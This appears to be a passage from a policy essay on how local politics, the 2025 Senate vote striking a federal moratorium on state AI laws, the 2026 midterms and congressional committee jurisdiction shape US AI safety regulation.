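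The most serious objection to a pause on new data centres is that it targets the wrong thing. A limit on megawatts applies equally to a site that serves hospital records and one that trains a model capable of cyberattacks. It doesn't require anyone to test a model, and developers can keep improving models on the chips they have. Defenders answer that computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so even a crude limit gains time. The evidence so far suggests that pauses have gained very little, though a national pause might do much more than scattered local ones.

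The argument about leverage depends on who sets the conditions for ending a pause, not on how much time the pause gains. Hinojosa wants laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants developers to use union labour, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy, according to Cleanview. Neither list includes testing an AI model. Rystad Energy observed that most of the winning candidates had campaigned on making data centres pay for the costs they impose on the grid. Large developers can afford to do that, and once they have, many voters will have what they wanted and safety advocates will have lost them as allies.

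The critics therefore seem to have the better argument about whether safety groups should join local campaigns against data centres. The case for an alliance is stronger in a legislature that is going to impose a pause anyway. A safety group there could ask for one more condition, such as an outside audit for any company that uses the site to train a leading model, without having to claim anything about water.

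### The vote of July 2025

A different set of interests had already helped AI safety the year before. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it because it violated states' rights.

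In the Senate, Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband. A state would have had to suspend its AI laws to receive some of the funds. This link to spending let the provision stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass.

Opponents of the ban had several motives. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected to losing power to protect their residents. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the ban and defended the states' right to make their own laws. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on harmful online products, and musicians wanted to keep laws against AI copies of their voices. Some AI safety advocates opposed the ban because of catastrophic risk, but most of the Republicans who turned against it emphasised other reasons.

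Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, combined several of these interests. She had long worked on children's online safety, and her state, home to the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers' voices from AI imitation. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn's allies thought this wording was too weak, and she abandoned the deal within a day.

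She then offered an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The total overstates opposition to the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, the amendment needed only four Republican votes to pass.

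Blackburn may have had her own career in mind, since she announced her run for governor of Tennessee the following month. That doesn't make her concern for children insincere, and we can't tell from the record how much each motive mattered. But she was willing to accept a ban that protected children and musicians while stopping states from enforcing most other AI laws. If Cruz had offered her stronger exemptions, the ban might well have survived, with no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

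Removing the ban gave states room to pass the safety laws that followed. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months later, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December. The House version would have made such laws unenforceable for a decade. Under the Senate version, a rich state might have given up the broadband money and regulated anyway, but others would probably have waited. Making AI catastrophes less likely was mostly a by-product, but self-interest still seems to pass the strict test for credit, because the ban's opponents would probably have lacked the votes without the senators who cared about children, musicians and state powers.

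### What the midterms told politicians

According to Curi, Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts in 2026 attacking Republicans who had voted in 2025 for the ban, which would have gutted state AI laws, and challengers beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. This is close to how Wittman expected political competition to work, since few voters would have noticed an obscure clause in a budget bill unless an opponent pointed it out. However, Democrats gained seats across the country that year, so many of these incumbents might have lost even without the advertisements.

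*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 56% combines two issues, so it includes both voters worried about their electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction. It also doesn't show how AI ranks against other concerns. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

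Voters did not turn against the technology industry on every question. Early returns in California suggested that a 5% wealth tax on billionaires would fail. The state's technology leaders had spent heavily to oppose the tax, although prominent Democrats opposed it too.

Members of the new Congress therefore have a strong reason to propose measures on data centres and electricity prices, and a weaker one to write rules on dangerous models. A member who makes data centres pay for new power lines can show voters the result on their electricity bills.

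### The new Congress and its committees

Bills that have not passed, including the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Limits on chip sales will also need a new bill unless they pass with the defence bill in December. Democrats will control both chambers, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

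Investigations need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said after the election that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Hearings could make voters more likely to learn about neglected risks, which is the condition under which ambition produces good policy in the agency model. But they could also become a contest to embarrass famous executives, which would please voters without showing them whether a safety test works.

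Committee chairs' interest in their own power will partly determine which committees hold hearings on AI. A chair's influence comes from the subjects her committee controls, and AI falls under many committees. In the House, Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection and electricity, Science covers the federal standards institute that tests AI models, Judiciary covers liability and antitrust, and Foreign Affairs covers chip exports. In the Senate, the Banking Committee covers chip exports. A single committee for all of AI would take some jurisdiction from each of these chairs.

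Climate policy provides an example. After Democrats won the House in 2006, Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a special committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, saw it as a threat to his committee and said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The compromise was a committee, chaired by Ed Markey, that could hold hearings but not write bills. The House passed a major climate bill in 2009, but only after Henry Waxman had replaced Dingell as chair, and the bill then died in the Senate.

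A special AI committee could follow the same pattern, questioning developers in public while older committees kept control of the laws. Without one, each committee chair has a reason to favour rules that give work to the agencies she already oversees. Congress might then pass one law on chips, another on children and a third on electricity, with no committee responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control.

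One advantage of divided jurisdiction is that a developer that wins over one committee chair can still face questions from another. But answering every committee can also exhaust officials. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the Department of Homeland Security reported to at least 88 committees and subcommittees, and urged Congress to reduce the number. Congress gave the department its own committees, but the older ones kept much of their authority over it.
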